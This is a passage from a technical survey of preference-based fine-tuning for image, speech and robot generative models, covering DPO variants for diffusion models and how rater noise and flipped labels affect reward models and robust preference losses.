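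$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c,x_w) - \hat r_\theta(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}.$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss for reward models, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the *implicit reward*. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO computes the reward from the generator's own probabilities, so it trains no separate reward model, but it still assumes that a reward function exists and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

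Suppose the reference model produces answer A 2% of the time and answer B 4% of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The generator starts as a copy of the reference, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If training moves both answers to 3%, the implicit rewards become 0.20 and −0.14, and the predicted chance rises to 59%. If 73% of raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1. The ratio of A's probability to B's must then grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or 7.4. For $\beta = 0.1$, the factor would be about 22,000.

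The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If A fell from 2% to 1% and B from 4% to 0.5%, the predicted chance would be 67%. The loss would be lower than in the first case, although the generator would write A, the preferred answer, half as often as before training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that expected reward rises when the loss falls.

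### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion models can't compute the exact $\pi_\theta(x|c)$ this loss needs, because many denoising paths could lead to the same image and its probability is the sum over all of them. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) estimated that backpropagating through even one path of 20 to 50 noisy images would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory.

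Bram Wallace and colleagues published one solution, Diffusion-DPO, in 2023. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) sets out its derivation. The derivation first defines the reward for a whole denoising path, which puts an average over paths inside the function $-\log\sigma$. Because that function is convex, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss, by Jensen's inequality. This bound splits into separate denoising steps. Finally, the derivation replaces the generator's own noisy images with ones made by adding noise to the finished picture.

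One training step then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, and adds random noise $\epsilon$ to each at a randomly chosen level $t$.
2. The generator and the frozen reference model both predict the noise in each image.
3. For each image, the program calculates how much smaller the generator's error is than the reference model's:

$$r_t(x) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2 .$$

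4. It updates the generator to lower

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[r_t(x_w)-r_t(x_l)\big]\right).$$

The generator thus learns to denoise preferred images better, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones. Tiny differences in error are enough to matter. With $\beta = 5{,}000$, a common setting, suppose the generator's error is 0.0998 against the reference's 0.1000 on the preferred image, and 0.1202 against 0.1200 on the rejected one. The two differences add up to 0.0004, which corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the first image. Newer generators predict a velocity instead of noise. *ColorFLUX* (2026), which colours old photographs, uses the same loss with velocity errors.

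Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. According to Lamba and colleagues, the trained model beat the original SDXL on visual appeal and match to the prompt, and also beat SDXL with a refinement model added. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports less consistent gains in automatic scores. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76 but left its aesthetic score at 5.99.

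### D3PO's missing constant

Yang and colleagues' method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as a separate decision, as DDPO does. Write $s$ for the state before a step and $a$ for the cleaner image that the generator draws. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward that the finished image can be expected to earn after that action. Yang and colleagues apply the DPO argument to a single step and obtain

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} .$$

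Using this in the Bradley–Terry model gives a DPO loss for each step, so the program never has to hold a whole path in memory.

The formula lacks a normalising constant. The proof treats $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$ as a probability distribution, but it sums to 1 only by coincidence. The correct formula adds $\beta\log Z(s)$, which measures how promising the state is before the action. This term cancels if both candidates are in the same state. D3PO makes both images from the same starting noise, so the term cancels at the first step. After that the noisy images differ, so it doesn't cancel at the other 19 of the 20 steps used in the experiments.

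Suppose that at the tenth step the extra term is 2 for the preferred image and 1 for the rejected one, and that the step adds 0.3 for the preferred image and nothing for the rejected one. The values of $Q$ are then 2.3 and 1.0, a gap of 1.3. The tenth step produced only 0.3 of that gap and the first nine produced the rest, but D3PO's loss trains the tenth step as if it had produced all of it.

This undermines the paper's claim that D3PO is equivalent to learning the optimal reward model and then training on it. The proof that another approximation is harmless also has a gap, since it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. But the updates still make the steps that led to preferred images more likely, and DDPO works even though it also gives every step the same credit. D3PO is best seen as a plausible heuristic and judged by its results. Diffusion-DPO avoids the problem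 because it assigns a reward to the whole path, so its constant depends only on the prompt.

### D3PO with computed scores and with people

In the first group of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the three tasks from the DDPO experiments (small files, large files and high aesthetic scores), with 45 animal names as prompts. Instead of human raters, a program chose the image with the better score. Training ran for 400 rounds of 80 images, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds. D3PO did nearly as well as DDPO and DPOK, which used the actual scores. Knowing which image was better, but not by how much, was therefore almost as useful as knowing the scores, at least when the preferences contained no errors.

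The second group used real judgements:

| Task | What people judged | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 1,000 images in each of 5 rounds | more normal hands |
| Anime characters | images for 442 prompts | deformities fell sharply, then levelled off |
| Safety | 1,000 images in each of 10 rounds | consistently safe images |
| Match to prompt | 4,000 pairs in each of 10 rounds | preferred to three alternatives |

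For the first three tasks, the generator made seven images from the same starting noise and a person marked the bad ones. D3PO treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one, so three deformed hands and four normal ones would give 12 pairs for little labelling effort. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't compare them with another method's. The hand images all came from the prompt "1 hand", and after training they mostly showed an open hand with spread fingers, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding difficult poses. For the safety task, one person labelled the images and another checked them, and the paper lists only 14 prompts.

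The test of prompt matching is stronger. Sixteen people supplied the training comparisons, and five others judged the images that four generators made for 300 prompts. They favoured D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, where chance would be 25%. They favoured the image from a method that weights training images by a reward model's score 18.7% of the time, the original generator's 14.7%, and that of a generator fine-tuned on the preferred images alone 11%. The margin is large, but the study didn't compare D3PO with DDPO, DPOK or Diffusion-DPO.

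### Learning from single labels

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, removed the need for pairs. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, takes its initials from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each image needs only a label, $w = 1$ for good or $w = -1$ for bad. Training maximises the average of

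$$\sigma\big(w\,[\,Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_{\text{ref}}\,]\big).$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is D3PO's expression for $Q$ at one denoising step, with $\pi^*$ replaced by the generator being trained. The term $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is an estimate of how far the generator has moved from the reference model on average. Training raises the probability of denoising steps towards good images by more than this average, and does the reverse for steps towards bad images.

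The normalising constant is also unknown here. Without a second image it cannot cancel out, so a single average has to replace it for both easy and hard prompts.

Unlike DPO's loss, the sigmoid is flat at both ends. If its input is −4, meaning that the generator strongly contradicts the label, the slope is only 0.02, while the corresponding factor in DPO is 0.98. Diffusion-KTO therefore learns little from such an image, which helps if the label is wrong but loses useful information if it is right. In a test with two-dimensional points, Li and colleagues found that training with a DPO-like function made the model avoid the bad points so strongly that it also missed the good ones. Training with the sigmoid better balanced avoiding bad points with producing good ones.

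The Diffusion-KTO study trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, counting an image as good if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. Because these labels came from pairs, the experiment doesn't test thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single images. Crowdworkers then compared images for 100 prompts. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original generator 75% of the time, to fine-tuning on the good images 72% of the time, and to Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time. The study collected 300 answers in total. If each comparison got 100, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which still leaves Diffusion-KTO ahead.

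The results differ with automatic judges. Kang and colleagues used five, including PickScore and ImageReward, to compare each method's images with the original generator's. Diffusion-KTO won 76.5% of the time on average, and plain fine-tuning on the images people preferred won 76.8%. A likely reason is that the Pick-a-Pic images came from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, as *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) points out, so a model can improve by copying them without learning what people prefer.

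### What the implicit reward has learned

If DPO works as derived, the trained generator should also distinguish preferred images from rejected ones. Kang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set. Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward was higher for the preferred image in 48.3% of pairs, and Diffusion-KTO's in 50.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and ImageReward reached about 65% on its own held-out pairs. The measurement may explain part of the failure, because the implicit reward $r_t$ varies with the random noise. Still, the result suggests that these generators improved for reasons other than learning the raters' preferences.

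Kang and colleagues blame two features of the training. The frozen reference model holds the generator back, and the implicit reward is much smaller at the early denoising steps, which settle an image's composition, than at later ones. They therefore replace the reference with the current generator at regular intervals until the reference has drifted a set distance from the original, then freeze it. Without this limit, frequent replacement ruined the images. They also sample the early denoising steps more often and give them more weight.

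Together, these changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8%, and its accuracy on the validation pairs to 60.1%. Replacing the reference accounted for most of the gain in win rate. Lowering $\beta$ alone, from 5,000 to 1,000, had almost no effect, and raising the learning rate fivefold cut the win rate to 24%. However, all of these win rates are based on reward model scores. The validation accuracy is more convincing because it measures agreement with human choices.

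Another weakness is that Diffusion-DPO can lower its loss by becoming worse at denoising rejected images, without improving on preferred ones, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers generators towards behaviour outside their training data, applied Diffusion-DPO repeatedly to new batches and found it unstable. Several changes made it much more stable, including a limit on how far the error on rejected samples could rise.

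*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) tries to fix the training signal by supervising each denoising step separately. Fifteen raters made 450 comparisons between images from this method and images from Diffusion-DPO. They preferred the new method's images 42.9% of the time and Diffusion-DPO's 36.0%, and the rest were ties. If the comparisons that weren't ties had been decided by chance, a difference this large would occur about one time in ten. All the preference methods in the paper also increased the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from a reference set, compared with the model before preference training.

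### Old comparisons and new ones

DPO can learn from any pair of outputs, whichever generator made them, so it can use public datasets. However, the images in those datasets don't change as generators improve. Fine-tuning on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic helped Stable Diffusion 1.5, but *Diffusion-RPO* reports that it made SDXL worse, probably because SDXL's own images were already better. A preference loss learns from the difference between two images rather than copying one, so it is less vulnerable to this problem. But if the current generator would never make either image, the comparison does little to improve the images it does make.

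The alternative is to collect comparisons of the current generator's outputs as training proceeds. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes research on language models which found that DPO performs worse when the preference data differ from the model's own outputs, and that collecting data in repeated rounds works better than using one fixed dataset. The loss can stay the same, because continually renewing the data in effect makes DPO an online method.

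"Online" can mean two things, though. *D2PO* (2024) observes that many online methods renew the outputs but not the human preferences:

| | Outputs come from | Labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | older generators | people, once |
| SAIL | the current generator | the generator's implicit reward |
| D3PO | the current generator | people, every round |

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gets new training pairs from the generator itself, without further human ratings. It first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human comparisons. The generator then made eight images for each new prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of noise, became a new training pair. The evaluation used automatic scores and no human judges. After three rounds, the average ImageReward score was 0.23, compared with 0.07 after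 the human data alone and 0.21 for Diffusion-DPO trained on all 851,000 pairs. On PickScore, SAIL scored slightly lower than Diffusion-DPO trained on all the pairs (21.00 against 21.07).

It is puzzling that this works if the implicit reward is little more accurate than guessing. Averaging over noise should help, and the best and worst of eight images differ more than a typical pair. When the researchers paired two of the images at random instead, the first round produced roughly four fifths of the gain in ImageReward score, but only half the gain in aesthetic score and less than a fifth of the gain in HPSv2 score. The procedure also can't correct a mistaken preference, because it adds no new human judgements. When He and colleagues stopped mixing the original human comparisons into the second round, images from different starting noise began to look alike and the implicit reward became less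 accurate.

D3PO collects new labels in every round, but its prompt-matching test alone involved 40,000 image pairs. It also uses each round's generator as the reference for the next, so the KL penalty limits how much the generator changes in each round but not in total. Nobody appears to have isolated the benefit of new labels by training the same image generator twice, once on old pairs and once on new ones, with the same loss and number of human comparisons. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) leaves controlled comparisons of online and offline methods to future work.

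## How noisy are perceptual ratings, and what does noise do to each method?

Some human ratings are wrong, whether a developer collects them once or in every round of training. A rater might click the wrong picture, overlook a sixth finger, or give a 3 to a voice they would have given a 4 the day before. *Rater noise* is the part of this error that would average out if people repeated the same judgement under the same conditions. Repetition doesn't remove lasting differences between raters or shifts caused by context, so those are a separate problem.

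### How far raters disagree

The cleanest way to measure noise is to have the same person rate the same output twice. Researchers more often compare different people's ratings, which is easier to arrange but mixes noise with differences of taste.

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had six annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, score 90 generated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artifacts. On 62.2% of the images, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, which the paper counts as extreme disagreement. One outlying score among the six is enough to create that gap, so the figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If the annotators' errors were independent and roughly normally distributed, a typical error of about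 0.7 points each would produce a similar figure.

The same six people then marked the faulty regions of each image with a brush, and a program calculated the share of pixels they had marked. They also judged, in three formats, whether images contained the words the prompt asked for. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

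| What the annotators judged | Format | Alpha | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 62.2% |
| Artifacts | marked regions | 0.82 | 0% |
| Text in the image | correct or not | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| Text in the image | graded score | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Text in the image | each word correct or not | 0.89 | 3.9% |

Marking regions probably improved agreement, since the confidence intervals for the two alphas don't overlap (0.27 to 0.50 for scores, 0.56 to 0.89 for regions). The fall in extreme differences from 62.2% to 0% is much weaker evidence, because the paper counts a difference as extreme only if it covers 40% of the scale. For regions, that means two annotators would have to differ by 40% of the whole picture. If one marked a deformed hand and the other marked nothing, the difference wouldn't count as extreme.

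On the graded scores, the same people reached 0.81 for text and only 0.39 for artifacts, so a dataset's noise depends heavily on what the raters judge.

Annotators disagree somewhat even on factual questions. In *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five annotators answered 288 yes-or-no questions about whether generated images showed a piece of knowledge correctly. They were unanimous on 82.64% of the questions, with an alpha of 0.766. Annotators who each made independent mistakes on about 4% of questions would be unanimous about that often.

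ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of image pairs. At that rate of agreement, the best possible reward model would match a single annotator between 65% and 77% of the time, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of people prefers the more popular image. Two people then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 65% when $p$ is 77%, and a model that always picked the popular image would match a single annotator 77% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would still be 65%, but no model could exceed 65% accuracy. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% therefore may or may not leave room for improvement.

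### What averaging buys

If single ratings of an item have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $n$ independent ratings has a typical error, the *standard error*, of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) uses a speech collection with eight ratings per clip. If a clip's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of eight ratings has a standard error of 0.35. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 100 ratings, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 400.

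The difference between two clips' mean ratings is noisier than either mean, because both means contain errors. With eight ratings per clip, the difference has a standard error of 0.5. If one clip is truly better by half a point, the ratings will rank the clips wrongly about 16% of the time.

To compare synthesisers rather than clips, researchers can pool ratings over many sentences. The same collection has 304 ratings per system, which would leave an error of about 0.06 if all of them were independent. They aren't quite independent, because a listener who dislikes one synthesiser's accent will mark it down on every sentence, and more sentences from that listener don't correct the error. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a reanalysis of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a competition between speech synthesisers. The ranking and the number of statistically significant differences changed with the number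 of listeners and the sentences included, and the significance results became stable only at 30 listeners. That threshold is specific to that test, since systems closer in quality would need more listeners.

### Flipped comparisons in a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some mistakes, but it assumes that they become rare when the difference is large. An inattentive rater makes them on obvious pairs too. The simplest way to describe this is to say that each answer comes out the wrong way round with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If the proper probability of preferring A is $p$, the recorded one is

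$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

If the true gap is 1, $p$ is 73.1%. If 20% of the answers are reversed, A wins $0.8 \times 73.1\% + 0.2 \times 26.9\% = 63.9\%$ of the recorded comparisons. A reward model trained on them learns a gap of $\log(0.639/0.361)$, or 0.57. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

| True gap | Learned with 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
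|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |

Random flips preserve the order of the outputs as long as fewer than half the answers are flipped, but they shrink the gaps between learned rewards, large gaps more than small ones. With 20% flipped, no learned gap can exceed 1.39, because even the worst output wins a fifth of the time. The gaps are also no longer additive. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the flipped data imply a gap of 0.57 for each step but only 0.99 between A and C, rather than 1.14, so the reward model can only fit a compromise.

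The developer can offset much of the shrinkage by making training follow the reward more strongly. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$, a learned gap of 0.57 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3.1 instead of 7.4, and a smaller $\beta$ would restore most of the difference.

The more serious problem is that noise increases the number of comparisons needed. Flipping 20% of the answers shrinks A's lead over an even split to 60% of its original size, so detecting the lead with the same confidence takes about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many comparisons. With 30% flipped, it takes more than six times as many.

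All this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outputs. Suppose image A is better than image B by 1, but B is brighter, and 40% of raters simply pick the brighter image. The others prefer A 73% of the time, so A wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores B higher by 0.25. More data of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Errors can distort the reward even when they favour neither image. Suppose raters reverse 10% of their answers about colour but 40% of their answers about hands, which take closer inspection. The reward model then learns to score an improvement worth 1 as 0.78 for colour but only 0.19 for hands. It still ranks images correctly on colour alone and on hands alone, but a generator trained on it would give up well-formed hands for slightly better colour.

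When a reward model is trained on mean opinion scores with squared error, random rating errors that average zero leave the target unchanged, so the scale of the model's scores doesn't shrink. Near the ends of the rating scale, however, the errors can't average zero. For example, raters can't give a perfect clip more than 5, so nothing offsets the ratings that are too low.

### Wrong labels in a preference loss

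DPO uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, so flipped labels shrink its implicit reward gaps in the same way. Each label pushes up the gap between the labelled winner and the labelled loser, with a weight equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite label.

If the generator has learned that A is better than B with 95% confidence, a correct label raises that confidence with a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label lowers it with a weight of 0.95, so one wrong label cancels nineteen correct ones. When everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are wrong, the two effects balance at a confidence of 80%.

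That balance requires several labels for the same pair, or other pairs from which the generator learns the same thing. With one comparison per pair, a large network can fit each wrong label individually. No other label counters the wrong one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. DPO puts this mistake directly into the generator's probabilities. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but its developers can test it on held-out comparisons before using it to train a generator.

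Researchers have proposed several corrections. Writing $L(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the ordinary loss, *conservative DPO* treats every label as if it had a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(u) + \varepsilon\,L(-u).$$

*Robust DPO* subtracts the second term instead and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(u) - \varepsilon\,L(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows how hard one label pushes the gap in its own direction under each loss, for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

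| Probability the generator gives to the label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO reduces the gap once the generator's confidence passes 80%, so no single label can drive the gap to infinity. But the method doesn't recover the true gap.

On average, robust DPO recovers the gradient that DPO would give with clean labels. At 95% confidence, correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.38 and flipped ones subtract 0.2 × 1.28, which leaves the clean-label value of 0.05. But each label has a larger effect on the gradient than in standard DPO, so the total varies more, and the cancellation needs plenty of data. Both corrections also need an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

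*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) needs no such estimate. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed gap, which in the units used here is

$$\left(u-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

A flipped label changes IPO's target for the gap from ½ to −½. If 20% of the labels are flipped on a pair that everyone agrees about, the gap settles at 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Random flips at this rate shrink every IPO gap by the same factor of 0.6, so the gaps stay in proportion, unlike under Bradley–Terry. But if a pair's only label is wrong, IPO trains the model toward the wrong order.

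### RoDiF's voting rule

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) try another approach, which lets the model leave some labels unsatisfied. They apply it to diffusion policies, which are diffusion models that generate a robot's movements rather than pictures. Each comparison casts a soft vote $\sigma(u_i)$, close to 1 if the policy agrees with the label and close to 0 if it doesn't. Leaving out two constants at or near 1, the loss for $N$ votes is

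$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(u_i)-(1-\gamma)N\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest share of labels that the developer thinks may be wrong.

With ten comparisons and $\gamma = 0.3$, the policy needs to agree with about seven labels. If two labels are wrong, a policy that matches the person's real preferences agrees with eight, so there is less pressure to change it. DPO would keep pushing it to fit the two wrong labels. As in Diffusion-KTO, a label that the policy strongly contradicts also gets little weight.

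Vatsa and colleagues prove that if at most a share $\gamma$ of the labels is wrong, the policy with the right preferences is among the solutions. It may not be the only solution. In the same case, a policy that satisfied both wrong labels and five of the eight correct ones would also reach seven votes.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks that a robot could complete in several ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and chose one way as the preferred one. A program paired runs that showed the preferred behaviour with runs that didn't, then reversed a random share of the labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the preferred behaviour.

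| Task | Before training | 0% wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Pushing blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sorting blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Aligning a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stacking blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Wrong labels hurt RoDiF's performance little on most tasks. Ordinary DPO did about as well as RoDiF with clean labels but fell behind as the share of wrong labels rose, up to the 40% maximum tested. On the obstacle task, IPO reached 63%, 47% and 58% at the three noise levels. It did better with 30% of the labels wrong than with 20%, so chance must account for a good part of these figures. The paper reports zero uncertainty for RoDiF's results on that task, which suggests a single training run.

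Several features of the tests made the noise easier to handle than real mistakes would be. The program chose the labels to reverse at random, whereas people make more mistakes on some outputs than on others. For two tasks, the researchers set $\gamma$ according to the noise level, which they knew because they had added the noise, and for the other three they used 0.45 throughout. They also paired every preferred run with every non-preferred run. With ten of each, every preferred run appears in ten pairs, so if two have the wrong label, the eight correct labels outweigh them. A dataset in which each image appears in only one comparison lacks this protection.

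### Noise in an estimated gradient

Perturbation methods have to extract a direction from each answer as well as an order. Suppose the score is linear near a vowel, with gradient $g$, and HumanGAN's listener hears the vowel with a perturbation $\delta$ added and subtracted. The answer is then

$$a = 2\,\delta\cdot g + e,$$

where $e$ is a random error with standard deviation $s$. By HumanGAN's formula, the errors contribute

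$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}e_r\,\delta_r$$

to the estimated gradient. In any one feature, each product $e_r\delta_r$ has variance $s^2\sigma^2$. The sum of $R$ independent products has variance $Rs^2\sigma^2$, and dividing by the square of $2\sigma^2R$ leaves $s^2/(4\sigma^2R)$. Adding this up over $d$ features gives the total variance from rater noise:

$$\frac{d\,s^2}{4\sigma^2R}.$$

HumanGAN used two features, with $\sigma = 1$ and $R = 5$. If a listener's error is typically 0.5, one step on the answer scale, the gradient estimate has a variance of 0.025 and a typical error of 0.16. The random choice of perturbations adds about as much variance again, which raises the typical error to 0.22. By comparison, a bell-shaped naturalness curve with variance 9 has a slope of 0.20 three units from its peak, so the estimate for a single vowel is mostly noise, even in this very small problem.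 Training can still work because 100 vowels share the generator's 42 weights, and their errors partly cancel.

Because of the factor $d$, the number of answers needed for the same total error grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Going from 2 dimensions to the 16,384 that Stable Diffusion normally uses takes 8,192 times as many answers, so HumanGAN's five answers per vowel would become 40,960 answers per picture at every update.

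Even this estimate is optimistic, because it keeps $\sigma$ at 1. Perturbing every coordinate by 1 moves a point about 1.4 units in 2 dimensions but 128 units in 16,384, much too far for the score to stay linear. Keeping the distance the same requires dividing $\sigma^2$ by 8,192, which multiplies the noise by another factor of 8,192. The number of answers needed then grows with the square of the dimension, in this case by a factor of about 67 million.

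A developer can avoid much of this by perturbing only a few directions that people notice. VoiceX, for instance, searched along 10 combinations of the 256 numbers that represent a voice. By the formula with $\sigma$ fixed, a gradient estimate would then need about 1/26 as many answers, but the search would miss improvements in every other direction.

### Choosing the size of a perturbation

The variance formula favours a large $\sigma$, but a large $\sigma$ also makes the measured slope a poorer guide to the slope at the centre. Take a single feature and the same bell curve, three units from its peak, where the true slope is 0.202. With five answers per vowel and a listener error of 0.5, the two kinds of error are:

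| $\sigma$ | Average estimated slope | Error from distance | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.000 | 1.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.037 |

The combined error is lowest when $\sigma$ is between 1.5 and 2, a little above the value of 1 that Fujii and colleagues chose by trial. With more answers the best $\sigma$ would be smaller, because averaging reduces the noise but not the error from distance.

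Very small perturbations cause another problem, which the table leaves out. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the two vowels typically differ in naturalness by about 0.04, but the answer scale has steps of 0.5, so most listeners would mark a tie. If all of them always did, the estimated slope would be zero no matter how many answered. Random error can help by moving some answers off the tie, slightly more often in the right direction than the wrong one.

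Tang and colleagues chose a perturbation size of 0.1 for the pictures they ranked themselves, following their rule of using the smallest noticeable change.

### Noisy rankings and small panels

Tang and colleagues also tested ZO-RankSGD with simulated ranking errors. They added random noise to each point's true score and ranked the points by the noisy scores. They chose this method because realistic errors are harder to simulate in rankings than in single comparisons. Flipping comparisons at random could put A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can express.

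ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as a method that used the noisy scores directly, and better on one of the two test functions. Tang and colleagues suggest that mild noise changes ranks less than it changes scores. This seems plausible because a small error often leaves the order unchanged, and even a huge one can only move a point to the top or bottom of the ranking. They call these results preliminary and offer no theory to explain them. The simulated errors also mostly swap points of similar quality, while a tired person may rank a clearly better point too low.

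ZPG asks $M$ people about each pair of outputs, and neither more updates nor more pairs can reduce the term $d^2\sqrt{(\log M)/M}$ in its bound, because ZPG converts vote shares into score differences nonlinearly. Suppose the true gap is 1 and ten people judge the pair. About 4% of the time, all ten choose the better output. For outputs made of 20 decisions, the limit that Zhang and Ying propose for unanimous answers then sets the estimated gap to 20. These cases add 0.87 to the average estimate, bringing it to 1.87. Asking ten people about each of a million pairs would still give an average of about 1.87. With 100 people per pair, unanimity practically never happens, and the average is within about 0.01 of the true gap.

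Small perturbations to the generator's weights magnify any remaining error. When the panel size $M$ is the limiting factor, the perturbation size in Zhang and Ying's theory is therefore proportional to $M^{-1/4}$, so halving it requires 16 times as many people.

Their simulations give some support for the role of $M$. In one, they split the panel into groups that worked in parallel, so each pair of outputs got fewer answers. Training went faster, but the final policy was worse. But in the tests with the Weibull model, panels of 100 did roughly as well as panels of 1,000, although the theoretical bound is on the order of $20^2 = 400$. The bound apparently overstates how many people the method needs, at least for simulated raters who follow a known formula.

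### Where to spend the ratings

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several ratings of each output or single ratings of more outputs. For training a reward model, more outputs are usually better. Eight ratings for each of 1,000 clips and one rating for each of 8,000 clips both give 8,000 independent errors to average over, but the 8,000 clips cover more kinds of speech, and the peculiarities of individual clips matter less.

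Repeated answers are more useful for test sets, where the researcher needs to know which output people really prefer, and ZPG requires them. They also show how noisy the labels are, but raters can disagree either because they are careless or because the two outputs are close in quality. Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$, which conservative and robust DPO need, directly from raters' mistakes on pairs with an obvious answer.

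If several people judge the same pair, keeping all their answers is better than replacing them with a majority verdict. For a true gap of 1, the majority of five people picks the better output 88% of the time, so a reward model trained only on majority verdicts would estimate the gap as 1.95.

A better question can save more answers than either choice. If alpha is read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the images, the mean of $k$ scores has a reliability of

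$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}.$$

In Eldesokey and colleagues' study, artifact scores had an alpha of 0.39, so matching the 0.82 that one annotator reached by marking regions takes seven annotators. Marking regions saves less work than this suggests, because painting a region takes longer than choosing a number. Marked area also differs from severity, since a small fault in an eye may spoil a portrait more than a large blur behind it. A generator trained to reduce the marked area would learn to fix the blur first.

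Some apparent noise comes from annotators not knowing what the subject should look like. When the same annotators judged whether images showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference images beside each picture cut this to 2.5%. Agreement (alpha) also rose from 0.47 to 0.57, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this gain is much less clear than the drop in "unsure" answers.

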